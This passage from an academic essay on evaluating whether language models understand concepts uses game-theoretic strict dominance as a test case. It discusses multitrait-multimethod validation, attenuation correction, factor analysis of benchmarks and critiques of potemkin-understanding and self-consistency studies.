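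Gilestro's complaint holds against critics who cannot name any result that would count in a model's favour, but not against a critic who says that the model has memorised the forty questions on a test, because an evaluator can check that by writing forty new ones. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, reject the general claim that memorisation and shallow shortcuts fully explain what language models do. Even if they are right, memorisation could still explain a particular model's score on a particular test.

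### Strict dominance as a test case

A concept from game theory, strict dominance, makes a good test case because its definition is short and exact. Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A strategy is strictly dominant for a player if it gives that player a higher payoff than each of the player's other strategies, whatever the other players do. In symbols, strategy $a$ is strictly dominant for player $i$ if

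$$u_i(a, s) > u_i(b, s)$$

for every other strategy $b$ that the player has and every combination $s$ of the other players' strategies, where $u_i$ is the player's payoff.

Suppose Ana and Ben own cafés in the same street, and each decides whether to advertise. The table shows their weekly profits in hundreds of pounds, with Ana's first.

| | Ben advertises | Ben does not advertise |
|---|---|---|
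| **Ana advertises** | 3, 3 | 7, 1 |
| **Ana does not advertise** | 1, 7 | 5, 5 |

If Ben advertises, Ana earns 3 by advertising and 1 by not advertising. If Ben does not advertise, she earns 7 by advertising and 5 by not advertising. Advertising is therefore strictly dominant for Ana, and the same reasoning applies to Ben.

A model that understands strict dominance should be able to tell it apart from related concepts such as weak dominance and Pareto optimality. A strategy is weakly dominant if it is at least as good as each alternative whatever the other players do, and better than each in at least one case. If Ana's earnings from not advertising when Ben advertises were 3 instead of 1, advertising would be only weakly dominant for her. Pareto optimality is a property of outcomes rather than strategies. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome would make one player better off without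 making another worse off. When both cafés advertise, the outcome is not Pareto optimal, because both owners would earn more if neither did. Understanding strict dominance is also different from being good at games, because a model could play well by guessing what opponents usually do, without knowing what strict dominance is.

An evaluator could reasonably expect a model that understands the concept to do six things with it.

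| Use | Example task | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Define | Say what makes a strategy strictly dominant | It pays more than each alternative, whatever the others do |
| Recognise | Is advertising strictly dominant for Ana if her payoff of 1 becomes 3? | No, because there is now a tie |
| Construct | Write a game in which Ana has a strictly dominant strategy and Ben has none | Any such game, which a short program can check |
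| Repair | Change one number in the game with the tie to make advertising strictly dominant for Ana | For example, lower her payoff for not advertising when Ben advertises from 3 to 2 |
| Infer | Ana learns that Ben will advertise. Should she change her plan to advertise? | No, if she wants the most profit |
| Apply | Read a story about two airlines deciding whether to charge for bags, and say whether either has a strictly dominant strategy | Depends on the profits in the story |

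The sorting view requires only recognition. Piantadosi and Hill's account makes inference central, and Mitchell and Krakauer's gives most weight to repair and to new settings. Under Fodor's condition about combination, the model should also be able to handle "a game in which neither player has a strictly dominant strategy". Principled understanding in Beckmann and Queloz's sense would require some internal procedure for comparing payoffs, not just a store of solved games. The octopus argument matters less here than for coconuts, because strict dominance is a relation between payoffs, not an object.

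Harding and Sharadin's checks are easy to build for this concept. Changing Ana's 1 to a 3 should change the model's answer about Ana, but changing all of Ben's payoffs should not, because whether a strategy is strictly dominant for Ana depends only on her own payoffs.

The claim should also name the system, as Chen and colleagues recommend. A few lines of code can check whether a strategy is strictly dominant, so a model that can write and run code might answer every recognition question correctly with a program, even if it makes mistakes without that tool.

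### Rival explanations

Luck is easy to rule out, since a model guessing at random would get twenty yes-or-no questions right only about once in a million attempts. Four other explanations of a high score are harder to rule out.

The model may have memorised the items. Textbooks explain dominance with a few famous games, especially the prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the café game. A model that has memorised the prisoner's dilemma should do well on the famous version and fail when one important number changes.

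A model that correctly identifies strictly dominant strategies may be using a surface cue, such as choosing the row that contains the player's largest payoff. This cue always works when a strictly dominant strategy exists, because that strategy pays more than any other against every choice the other players make, including the choice that gives the other strategy its best payoff. A model using the cue would therefore get a perfect score on a test made up only of such games. To detect the cue, the evaluator needs games with no strictly dominant strategy. For example, if Ben advertises, Ana might earn 1 by advertising and 3 by not advertising, while if he does not, she might earn 9 by advertising and 4 by not advertising. The largest payoff is in the advertising row, but advertising is not strictly dominant because Ana does better by not advertising when Ben advertises. MNLI had a similar weakness,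 since a model could label many of its examples correctly by using word overlap.

The model may have a similar but wrong concept. If it applies weak dominance in place of strict dominance, it will go wrong only when there are ties. If it labels a strategy dominant whenever the strategy leaves a player ahead of the opponent, changing Ben's payoffs will expose the error. A wrong concept can be hard to detect because the model may use it consistently. For example, the model could define, recognise and construct examples of weak dominance under the name of strict dominance, and its answers would all agree with each other.

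The last rival explanation is general ability. If the question defines strict dominance, any model that can follow instructions and compare numbers may get the answer right, even without having had the concept beforehand. The evaluator can leave out the definition, and can also test the model on an invented concept of similar difficulty that the question does define. If the model does equally well on both, its score on strict dominance provides little evidence of anything specific to that concept. The model may still understand strict dominance, though, because understanding a concept this simple may mostly consist of knowing the definition and reasoning well with it.

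## Reading agreement and distinctness from correlations

To check whether general ability explains high scores on strict dominance, an evaluator can test many models on several concepts and see which scores correlate. General ability is not the whole explanation if scores on one test of strict dominance predict scores on a differently designed test of strict dominance better than they predict scores on tests of other concepts.

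### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, gave psychologists a way to organise this comparison. They noted that every test combines some content with some way of asking about it. A multiple-choice history test measures both knowledge of history and skill at multiple-choice questions. Method variance is the part of a score that comes from the way of asking. Two multiple-choice tests may correlate strongly because they share content or because they share a format. To separate these explanations, a researcher needs at least two constructs and at least two methods of measuring each. The multitrait-multimethod matrix is the table of correlations among all the resulting tests.

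Suppose an evaluator tests 200 language models on strict dominance and Pareto optimality, using three methods. In the classification tests, a model labels strategies in payoff tables as strictly dominant or not, and outcomes as Pareto optimal or not. In the construction tests, it writes games that fit a description, and a short program checks them. In the disguised tests, it reads stories about airlines or flatmates that never mention game theory, and answers questions that depend on the concept. Each model therefore has six scores, one for each concept and method.

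The table below gives invented correlations between these scores. "SD" stands for strict dominance and "PO" for Pareto optimality. Bold numbers are correlations between tests of the same concept, and numbers in brackets are the tests' reliabilities.

| | SD classify | SD construct | SD disguised | PO classify | PO construct | PO disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD classify | (.85) | | | | | |
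| SD construct | **.60** | (.80) | | | | |
| SD disguised | **.56** | **.53** | (.80) | | | |
| PO classify | .34 | .17 | .16 | (.85) | | |
| PO construct | .19 | .27 | .17 | **.60** | (.80) | |
| PO disguised | .17 | .16 | .24 | **.53** | **.56** | (.80) |

The first of Campbell and Fiske's four requirements is that different methods of measuring the same concept should produce scores that correlate well above zero. The bold correlations here run from .53 to .60, which is convergent evidence.

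The other requirements are about discriminant evidence. Each bold number should be higher than the correlations in its row and column between tests that share neither a concept nor a method, which here are between .16 and .19. Campbell and Fiske found that published tests often failed this requirement, though they admitted it might seem too obvious to state.

A harder requirement is that a test correlate more with a different kind of test of the same concept than with the same kind of test of another concept. The two classification tests correlate .34, because some models are better at classifying in general. The strict dominance classification test correlates more strongly, at .60 and .56, with the other two tests of strict dominance, so it meets the requirement.

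Finally, the concepts should be related in the same pattern whichever methods the evaluator uses. With only two concepts there is one relationship, so there is little pattern to compare. If the evaluator added weak dominance as a third concept, it might correlate more strongly with strict dominance than with Pareto optimality, and that ordering should then hold throughout the table.

The evaluator might have got these results instead, which are also invented:

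| | SD classify | SD construct | SD disguised | PO classify | PO construct | PO disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD classify | (.85) | | | | | |
| SD construct | **.49** | (.80) | | | | |
| SD disguised | **.53** | **.53** | (.85) | | | |
| PO classify | .78 | .53 | .56 | (.85) | | |
| PO construct | .49 | .74 | .53 | **.53** | (.80) | |
| PO disguised | .49 | .49 | .78 | **.53** | **.49** | (.85) |

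The bold numbers are only slightly lower than before, so an evaluator who looked only at them might report good convergent evidence. But tests that share neither a concept nor a method now correlate between .49 and .56, so knowing that two tests share a concept does not help predict how strongly they correlate. General ability could produce all of that agreement. Tests that use the same method correlate between .74 and .78, which suggests a good deal of method variance as well. These results do not support a claim specifically about strict dominance.

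Real tests have failed in this way. Campbell and Fiske reanalysed a 1936 study of a social intelligence test, which included subtests on remembering faces, getting jokes and recognising people's mental states. These three correlated only .23 to .31 with one another. Subtests that differed in both content and method, such as memory for faces and vocabulary, correlated .29 to .40. The results gave no evidence that social intelligence was separate from general mental ability.

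Campbell and Fiske suggest that if two tests of the same concept do not correlate, both may be bad, one may be measuring something else, or the construct may not be a single thing. The last possibility matters for language models because classifying games and constructing them might depend on quite different mechanisms.

Even a good result only distinguishes a concept from the other concepts in the matrix. The first table suggests that the tests of strict dominance measure something different from Pareto optimality, but a model that confuses strict with weak dominance could still do well on most of them. Campbell and Fiske also recommended including constructs that should be unrelated, so the evaluator might add tests on the rhyme schemes of sonnets. If those correlated with the game theory tests as strongly as the game theory tests did with one another, that would suggest general ability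 explains the correlations.

### How unreliable tests lower a correlation

Random errors in a test make its scores correlate less with everything. If $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the reliabilities of two tests, and $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation their scores would have without random error, then the expected correlation is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}$$

In the first table, the classification and disguised tests of strict dominance correlate .56 and have reliabilities of .85 and .80. Dividing .56 by $\sqrt{.85 \times .80}$ gives a corrected correlation of about .68. If the evaluator used so few disguised stories that the disguised test's reliability fell to .25, the observed correlation would drop to about .31, below the .34 correlation between the two classification tests. The matrix would then fail one of Campbell and Fiske's requirements because the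 disguised test was too short, even though it measured the right thing.

The same formula can rule out unreliability as the explanation for a low correlation. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) had 25 models rate statements about their own behaviour and had people rate what the models wrote. One scale measured how cautious a model is about ambiguous requests. The human ratings of caution had a reliability of .62, so even a perfect measure of the same thing would be expected to correlate with them at only about .78. The observed correlation was −.14, or −.18 after correction, which is too low for noise in the ratings to explain.

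The correction also magnifies errors in the observed correlation. For verbosity, the models' self-descriptions correlated .40 with the human ratings, and the correction raised this to .71. But the 95% confidence interval for the original .40 ran from −.18 to .70, so the corrected figure is much less certain than it looks.

An evaluator also has to decide which kind of error to correct for. When Contreras repeated the questionnaire, the models' scores correlated at .965 or higher between runs. But when the questions presented short scenarios instead of statements to rate, the new scores were unrelated to the original ones, with an average correlation of −.07. Correcting for differences between runs would have barely changed that result.

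### Models, concepts and questions

A correlation depends on what the evaluator pairs up. In the tables above, each pair of scores belongs to one model, so the correlations describe differences between models. They don't depend on how well the models did overall, and would be the same if every model scored 30 points lower on the classification tests. Evidence from 200 models could therefore be strongly convergent even if all 200 had a poor grasp of strict dominance.

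An evaluator could instead test one model on 60 concepts and correlate its classification and construction scores across those concepts. A high correlation would mean the model is better at constructing examples of the concepts it classifies well. This is closer to what people want to know about a particular model, but it has a different confounder. Some concepts are easier or appear more often in training text, which could raise both scores.

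Correlations across models can differ from correlations across concepts. Larger models may be better at both classification and construction, which produces a strong correlation across models. Yet within each model, performance on the two tasks may be unrelated across concepts.

A third possibility is to pair individual questions. The evaluator might ask a model to classify a game and then to repair it, and check whether the model fails both tasks on the same games. Shared failures could come from trouble with the concept, but they could also occur because some games have large payoff tables that are hard to read.

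Some researchers treat repeated runs of one model as if they were different people. In *AI Psychometrics*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave four older models 13 statements about shopping on Amazon. The statements covered how useful and easy to use Amazon's product recommendations are and whether the respondent would buy there again. The models gave nearly the same ratings every time, so the researchers began each run with a random rating for one statement. The model then rated the others one at a time and could see its earlier ratings. After 500 runs per model, Li and colleagues concluded that all four models met the study's standard for discriminant validity and all except LLaMA-2 met the one for convergent validity.

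These correlations show that a model that begins by rating one statement highly tends to rate related statements highly, which could just be consistency in filling in a questionnaire. Each analysis used only one model, so the runs give no evidence about differences between models. All the statements used the same seven-point scale, so the study could not separate the effects of the constructs from those of the method.

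Correlations across models have a sampling problem too. Psychologists who test people usually want to draw conclusions about the population they sampled, but it is not clear what the population of language models would be. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a thesis by Ryan Kearns, mentions that companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and that the available models change quickly. A correlation among one year's models may not hold among the next year's.

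Many released models are also variants of one another. Ilić and Gignac (2024) started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and kept only 591 after removing redundant ones. An evaluator who counts near-copies as independent will be too confident in the results. Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty even when the models are independent. An observed correlation of .50 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly .39 to .60 with 200 models, but .13 to .75 with 25.

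The choice of models also affects the size of the correlation. A sample that includes both very weak and very strong models tends to produce high correlations between all tests, while a sample of only the strongest models tends to produce low ones. Neither set of correlations is the correct one for language models in general.

### General ability and model size

Factor analysis tries to explain a table of correlations with a few unobserved quantities, called factors. The basic equation for each model's scores is

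$$x = Lf + e$$

Here $x$ is the list of the model's scores on $p$ tests, $f$ is its values on $k$ factors, and $e$ contains random error and anything specific to a single test. $L$ is a $p \times k$ table of loadings, which measure how strongly each factor affects each test.

The correlations in the second invented table came from an equation of this kind, with one factor for general ability and one for each method. The strict dominance classification test has a loading of .70 on general ability and .50 on classification. The Pareto optimality classification test has loadings of .75 and .50. If the factors are independent and on a standard scale, the correlation between the tests is the sum of the products of their loadings:

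$$.70 \times .75 + .50 \times .50 = .775$$

This rounds to the .78 in the table. No factor for strict dominance was needed. The first table came from an equation with a separate factor for each concept and loadings of .70 to .80 on those factors.

Early factor analyses of real benchmarks found that the tests had a lot in common. According to Kearns's thesis, Burnell and colleagues (2023) found an average correlation of .56 between pairs of tasks across 29 models, and identified three factors, which they called language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. Ilić and Gignac tried to sort benchmarks into the abilities of Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, but could not get an acceptable fit. In the version that did fit, a single factor, which they called artificial general ability, affected every benchmark and accounted for 65.6% of the variance. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest,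 because language models have changed so much since.

Kearns suspected that factors like this one mostly reflect model size, meaning the number of adjustable values in a model. Larger models tend to do better on almost everything, which can make two tests correlate even if they have little else in common. Suppose two tests correlate .60 with each other, and each correlates .70 with the logarithm of model size. The correlation that remains after removing a straight-line effect of size is

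$$\frac{.60 - .70 \times .70}{\sqrt{(1-.70^2)(1-.70^2)}} \approx .22$$

Most of the agreement in this invented case would come from size.

Kearns checked this with 4,395 models from a public leaderboard and 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles and reasoning questions. The average correlation between subtasks was .64. After fitting a curve that predicted each subtask score from model size, Kearns correlated what was left over and got an average of .48. Size therefore accounted for only part of the agreement. The rest could reflect the quality of the training data, how well models follow instructions, or skill at multiple-choice questions, since all 19 subtasks used that format.

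Controlling for model size can also remove some of the variation the evaluator wants to measure. Larger models may do better on strict dominance because they understand it better. An evaluator should therefore report correlations both with and without controlling for size. If tests of strict dominance still correlate more strongly with each other than with other tests among models of similar size, there is a stronger case that they measure something specific to the concept.

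In Kearns's thesis, an ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance the factors explained. Scores level off near 100% and near the score expected from guessing, so a straight line fits them badly. When Kearns transformed the scores to address this and added model size as a variable, the analysis instead produced three factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a stand-in for size.

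The evidence does not show that size was responsible. Kearns also ran the analysis with the transformed scores but without size, and the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as before. The transformation alone was enough to split the dominant factor, so how dominant a general factor seems can depend on the scale of the scores.

Kearns also compared the new method with an earlier one by leaving out each subtask in turn and predicting the best models' scores on it. The new method had a lower average error (1.16 versus 1.47) and did better on 12 of the 19 subtasks. The difference was not statistically significant ($p = .637$), so these results do not show that the new factors predict performance better.

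A strong general factor weakens a claim about a single concept, because it offers another explanation for the same scores, but it does not refute the claim. Suppose every pupil in a school has studied French and German for the same number of years. Their scores in the two languages may correlate so strongly that nobody could tell the tests apart statistically. The pupils still know two languages, and a pupil who can speak French has shown more than general ability. Correlations can't separate the two subjects because no pupil has studied one without the other.

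Language models are in a similar position because most of them learn from much the same text. A researcher could get around this by training some copies of a model on text about strict dominance and others on text about Pareto optimality. If each copy improved mainly on the concept it was trained on, across all three kinds of test, that would be good discriminant evidence even if the scores of released models correlated almost perfectly.

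The general factor may be hard to interpret. Campbell and Fiske discuss a study that tested knowledge of mechanical and electrical facts with verbal and pictorial questions. One estimate attributed 61% of the systematic variance to a general factor, about 21% to the type of question and about 11% to the subject. The general factor might have been the multiple-choice format that all the tests shared, differences in how hard people tried, or real competence that helps with both subjects, such as workshop experience. Campbell and Fiske thought it would take more varied methods and more distinct subjects to tell which. They also treated the 11% as a minimum, since it left out any knowledge that the two subjects had in common.

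### What recent studies have measured

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study to apply these ideas to language models. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what they were supposed to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias. They left out eight benchmarks whose rankings of models seemed uninformative or unreliable. The rest had not been designed to test every construct by every method, so the researchers could not build a complete matrix. Instead, they compared average correlations within groups with those between groups.

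Benchmarks of reasoning correlated about as strongly with benchmarks of knowledge as with one another. Desai and colleagues found the same thing in the answers to individual questions, using a model from item response theory. It predicts the chance that language model $m$ gets question $q$ right from the model's ability $\theta_m$ and the question's difficulty $b_q$:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_m - b_q)}}$$

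For each pair of benchmarks, one analysis compared predictions that used a single ability score per language model with predictions that used a separate score for each benchmark. Accuracy was the probability of ranking a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Separate scores raised it by an average of only .011 when a reasoning benchmark was paired with a knowledge benchmark, and by .016 when both benchmarks tested reasoning. So using separate scores for reasoning and knowledge improved predictions no more than using separate scores for two reasoning benchmarks.

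The method can detect a difference when there is one. Models that did well on benchmarks for refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on benchmarks that test whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones, and separate ability scores improved the predictions by .062.

Desai and colleagues also found signs of method variance. They predicted the correlation between two benchmarks from whether the benchmarks shared a construct and whether they shared a scoring format. Sharing a format had about twice the effect of sharing a construct (.275 compared with .138). On tests of bias, a model's results for gender and race on the same benchmark agreed more than its results for gender on two different benchmarks. This is the pattern in the second invented table, where tests with the same method correlate more than tests of the same concept.

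When scored by accuracy, BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, correlated more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer John because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024, so they do not seem to depend on one generation of models. However, the analysis did not control for general ability, so the lack of separation between reasoning and knowledge could mean that the benchmarks measure one thing, or that models that are good at one are usually good at the other. The groupings were also broad. Two benchmarks meant to measure reasoning may define it differently, and a low correlation between them would not show that either is bad.

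Other studies have used the matrix for personality traits. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* applied it to two programs that infer psychological profiles from text.

In that 2026 paper, the two programs' scores for the same trait correlated only .06 on average, and their scores for different traits correlated about as weakly. The paper takes the weak correlations between different traits as a sign that both programs distinguish the traits. But two sets of random numbers would produce the same pattern, so low correlations between different traits are little evidence of distinctness when scores for the same trait don't agree.

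Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinates of Capability*, propose a matrix for properties such as how much a model's answers change when someone rewords the question. They treat answers as points in a space, where a small change in wording should move the point only a little. They therefore exclude formal logic, arithmetic and code, where changing one symbol can reverse the meaning. Strict dominance seems to fall outside their framework too, since changing one payoff can make a strategy stop being dominant.

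None of these studies builds a matrix for single concepts. Doing so would not take an enormous amount of computing, since six tests of 100 questions each, given to 50 models, would produce 30,000 answers. Finding enough variation between models may be harder. Desai and colleagues dropped four benchmarks because the best model scored barely higher than the median one. If nearly all current models answer simple questions about strict dominance correctly, their scores will hardly differ and the correlations will be mostly noise. The evaluator could add older and smaller models, but differences in size would then make it harder to tell understanding of strict dominance from general ability. Writing harder questions would avoid that problem, as long as the difficulty came from the concept and not from longer stories or bigger payoff tables.

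## Whether a model's uses of one concept agree

Correlations across many models do not show whether any one of them understands strict dominance. An evaluator can also check whether a single model's results agree across four tasks that test the concept, by asking it to define strict dominance, classify games, generate new ones and edit existing ones. A model that has only memorised a textbook definition may do well on the first task and badly on the rest.

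### The potemkin framework

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that exams can test people's understanding with a tiny share of the possible questions because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will expose the mistake.

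To make this precise, let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function $f: \mathcal{X} \to \{0,1\}$ that gives 1 to the strings it counts as valid and 0 to the others. There is one correct interpretation, $f^*$, and a set $\mathcal{F}_h$ of all the interpretations that people might have. A keystone set $S$ is a smallest set of questions for which

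$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \;\Rightarrow\; f = f^*$$

Only a person who understands the concept would get all of these questions right. A model has potemkin understanding if it gets them all right but its interpretation differs from $f^*$. Each string on which the two differ is called a potemkin, after the fake Potemkin villages.

For example, suppose people interpret strict dominance in only three ways: correctly, as weak dominance, or as having the largest payoff. In the version of the café game with a tie, Ana earns 3 when Ben advertises, whether or not she advertises. Advertising is not strictly dominant for her, but people with either wrong interpretation would say it is. So the question of whether it is strictly dominant is a keystone set by itself. Now suppose a model calls a strategy strictly dominant if it leaves Ana with more than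 Ben, whatever Ben does. Both cafés earn 3 when both advertise, so the model correctly answers no. It also answers no for the original café game, where advertising *is* strictly dominant, so the original game is a potemkin.

Mancoridis and colleagues show that keystones are valid tests for models if $\mathcal{F}_l = \mathcal{F}_h$, where $\mathcal{F}_l$ is the set of interpretations that models might have. Their further claim that tests made for people are valid *only* if models misunderstand concepts as people do doesn't follow, because a keystone set works for models as long as every wrong interpretation in $\mathcal{F}_l$ fails at least one of its questions. In the game with the tie, suppose Ben earns 2 instead of 3 when both cafés advertise. Ana is now ahead of Ben whatever he does, so the model answers yes and fails. The question now catches the model's mistake, even though no person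 shares it, and still works for people because none of their three interpretations depends on Ben's profits. Evaluators therefore need to find out what mistakes models make and write questions that catch them, whether or not people make the same ones.

The framework also doesn't distinguish careless mistakes from misunderstanding. Someone who knows what strict dominance is but misreads a number has, formally, an interpretation other than $f^*$. If such mistakes count as misunderstanding, there may be no keystones for people at all, since anyone can pass a test and then make a careless mistake. If they don't, a model's careless mistakes shouldn't count as potemkins either.

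### Defining and using 32 concepts

The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 12 literary techniques, 9 game theory concepts and 11 psychological biases. They treated a correct definition as the keystone for each concept and judged 94.2% of the models' 224 definitions to be correct.

Three tasks then tested whether the models could use the concepts they had defined. In classification, the models labeled each example as an instance of the concept or not. Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples. The examples of biases were 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the majority verdict of three psychologists counted as the right answer. In generation, the models wrote instances that met extra conditions, such as being about friendship, using dialogue and including the word "gravity". In editing,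 they changed an example so that it became an instance of the concept or stopped being one.

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB poem, but when it had to complete a line to rhyme with "out", it used "soft". When asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly answered that they don't.

Mancoridis and colleagues define the potemkin rate as how often a model fails to apply a concept it has defined correctly. For classification, where guessing is wrong half the time, they doubled the rate so that 1 means performance at chance.

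| Task | Reported potemkin rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generation | 0.40 | about 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | about 40% |

Doubling makes the classification result look worse than it was, and it is tempting to halve all three rates. But the researchers say they scaled only the classification values, and their standard errors confirm it. Gemini 2.0 has a rate of 1.00 for generating game theory examples, with a standard error of 0.00. That is possible if it failed every time, but not if 1.00 is a doubled 50%. (The version in the conference proceedings gives 0.44 as the overall rate for classification, but the rates it lists for the seven models average 0.55.)

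### What the failures might mean

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that people who can define these concepts would not make such mistakes, but they support this with examples they selected for the purpose, and no people did the tasks. Students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and many people use the word "game" correctly without being able to define it. If people who define Pareto optimality correctly also misclassify a quarter of the examples, then a correct definition doesn't establish that a person understands the concept, and the models' failures don't show anything peculiar to models. Guesses about how well people would do can be wrong. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) re-examines a report that models understand simple English statements worse than people do, and argues that the report's design and coding choices led it to overestimate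 people and underestimate models. Even with human results, an evaluator would need measurement invariance, meaning that the test relates to understanding in the same way in people and models.

A keystone made up of a single definition is easy to satisfy, so Mancoridis and colleagues also simulated larger ones, which added up to four correct classifications. They then counted a model as understanding a concept only if it got ten further classification questions right. Models did so 19% of the time with the definition alone and 40% of the time with four added questions. The researchers call the improvement modest, but getting all ten right is a strict standard. If all the questions were equally hard, a model would need to get about 85% of them right to have a 19% chance of meeting it, and about 91% to have a 40% chance. The researchers therefore learned a good deal more from a few questions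 about using the concept than from the definition.

Only about 13 of the 224 definitions were wrong, which is too few to determine whether models that define a concept correctly are better at using it.

Some of the failures may come from auxiliary demands, which are things a task requires besides the concept under test. The generation tasks in game theory had such demands. For Pareto optimality, a model had to write a game with three strategies for each player and an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes, sometimes without repeating any payoff. A model could understand the concept and still miscount the outcomes. Gemini 2.0 failed every generation task in game theory but classified about 82% of the game theory examples correctly.

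Newer models have similar problems. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) describes Claude Opus 4.7 trying to write palindromes. The model drafted, counted and revised, and clearly grasped the structure, but it scored 0.33 because it was off by one word in two of the three pairs.

Another explanation for such gaps, from *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025), is that models develop separate internal pathways for explaining a procedure and for carrying it out. The paper reports that models can explain flawlessly how to compare decimal numbers and then compare them wrongly. If this explanation is right, a correct definition is poor evidence that a model can use a concept, and failing to use the concept is poor evidence that the model misunderstands it.

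The results for psychological biases suggest that some answer keys were also debatable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes when generating and editing examples of biases, including when it had to write examples of two biases while avoiding a third. Yet its answers about the Reddit posts differed from the psychologists' about 31% of the time. These differences may come from how it interpreted the posts rather than from errors about what the biases are.

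If a model defines 94% of concepts correctly but classifies 72% of examples correctly, classification may just be the harder task. The overall rates don't show whether the model misclassifies examples of the same concepts for which it fails to generate or edit examples, so that has to be checked with a correlation across concepts.

### Tests in which a model marks its own work

A model that fails to use a concept correctly might apply it wrongly but consistently, or it might apply it differently from one question to the next. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write five instances and five non-instances of each of the 32 concepts. In a separate conversation, they asked each model whether an example it had written was an instance of the concept. The incoherence score is the share of contradictions, again doubled. It averaged 0.22, so the models contradicted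 themselves about 11% of the time. The share ranged from under 2% for OpenAI's o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. On game theory alone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted itself 52% of the time, slightly more than the 50% expected from random answers.

A model can be coherent and still make many errors. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, contradicted itself less often than DeepSeek-V3 (2% versus about 6%) but failed more of the editing tasks (52% versus 36%).

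The researchers then built an automated test that needs no human answer key after the initial question. They took questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exams. When a model answered one correctly, it wrote five more questions about the same concept and answered them. It then graded those answers without being told that it had written them. It also wrote a subtly wrong version of each answer and graded that. The researchers counted a potemkin each time the model rejected an original answer or accepted an altered one. This happened about 31% of the time, which they doubled to get a potemkin rate of 0.62.

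Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on the true rate. If the model rejects its own answer, they argue, either the answer or the grade was wrong, and either mistake shows that the model misunderstands the concept. The test also misses cases where the model gives a wrong answer and then accepts it, so the true rate could only be higher.

The logic is sound as a claim about mistakes, but it supports a much lower number than 0.62. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are wrong, $g$ the share of grades that are wrong, and $d$ the share of cases in which the grade is not the expected one. A right answer with a right grade never adds to $d$, so

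$$d \le a + g$$

For the altered answers, $a$ is the share that the model failed to make wrong. With $d \approx 0.31$, the average of $a$ and $g$ must be at least 0.155, so the result is compatible with each step going wrong about one time in six.

Not every mistake shows that the model misunderstands the concept. The instructions tell the model to accept an answer only if its reasoning is completely correct, so a single arithmetic error is enough for a rejection. The test also counts it as a potemkin when the model tries to make an answer wrong but leaves it right, then correctly accepts it. In addition, the test treats one multiple-choice question as a keystone, although a person could get it right by guessing.

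A disagreement can reveal little about whether a model understands a concept. In one of the researchers' own examples, a model correctly answered a question about second cousins, then wrote a new question in which one person's father and another person's mother have grandfathers who were brothers. It correctly answered that the two people are third cousins, then marked this answer as wrong. The model may not understand how cousins work, or it may have miscounted the generations once.

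The incoherence test and the automated test both measure whether a model agrees with itself, so their results should correlate positively. However, Gemini 2.0 had one of the lower incoherence scores (0.09) and the highest rate on the automated test (0.86), while Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a high incoherence score (0.61) and the lowest rate on the automated test (0.36). Across the nine models, the published figures correlate at about −.52. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −.88 to .22, but the results provide no convergent evidence that the two tests measure the same thing.

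### Self-consistency and medical mistakes

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) extended this approach to ten models, most of them newer, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In each of its 12 tests, a model produces something with a specified property and then judges whether the result has that property. For example, a model might rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "None of the above" is correct and then answer it, or write a correct answer with bad reasoning and then say whether the reasoning is bad. The study compares models and kinds of test, but it can't establish much about any one concept because its 3,951 trials were spread over 491 concepts, or about eight trials per concept.

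The results varied widely between tests. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged .89 when they judged their own valid examples, .40 on the "None of the above" test, and −.08 when they had to write incomplete reasoning and then recognise it as incomplete.

Mancoridis and Hitzig tested whether models that are more self-consistent are also more reliable. They used 215 physician-confirmed mistakes that models had made in medical conversations. For each of 49 medical concepts, such as seizure management and bleeding risk, they calculated the share of related mistakes that each model repeated. They then predicted this share from the model's self-consistency on the concept and its accuracy on medical exam questions.

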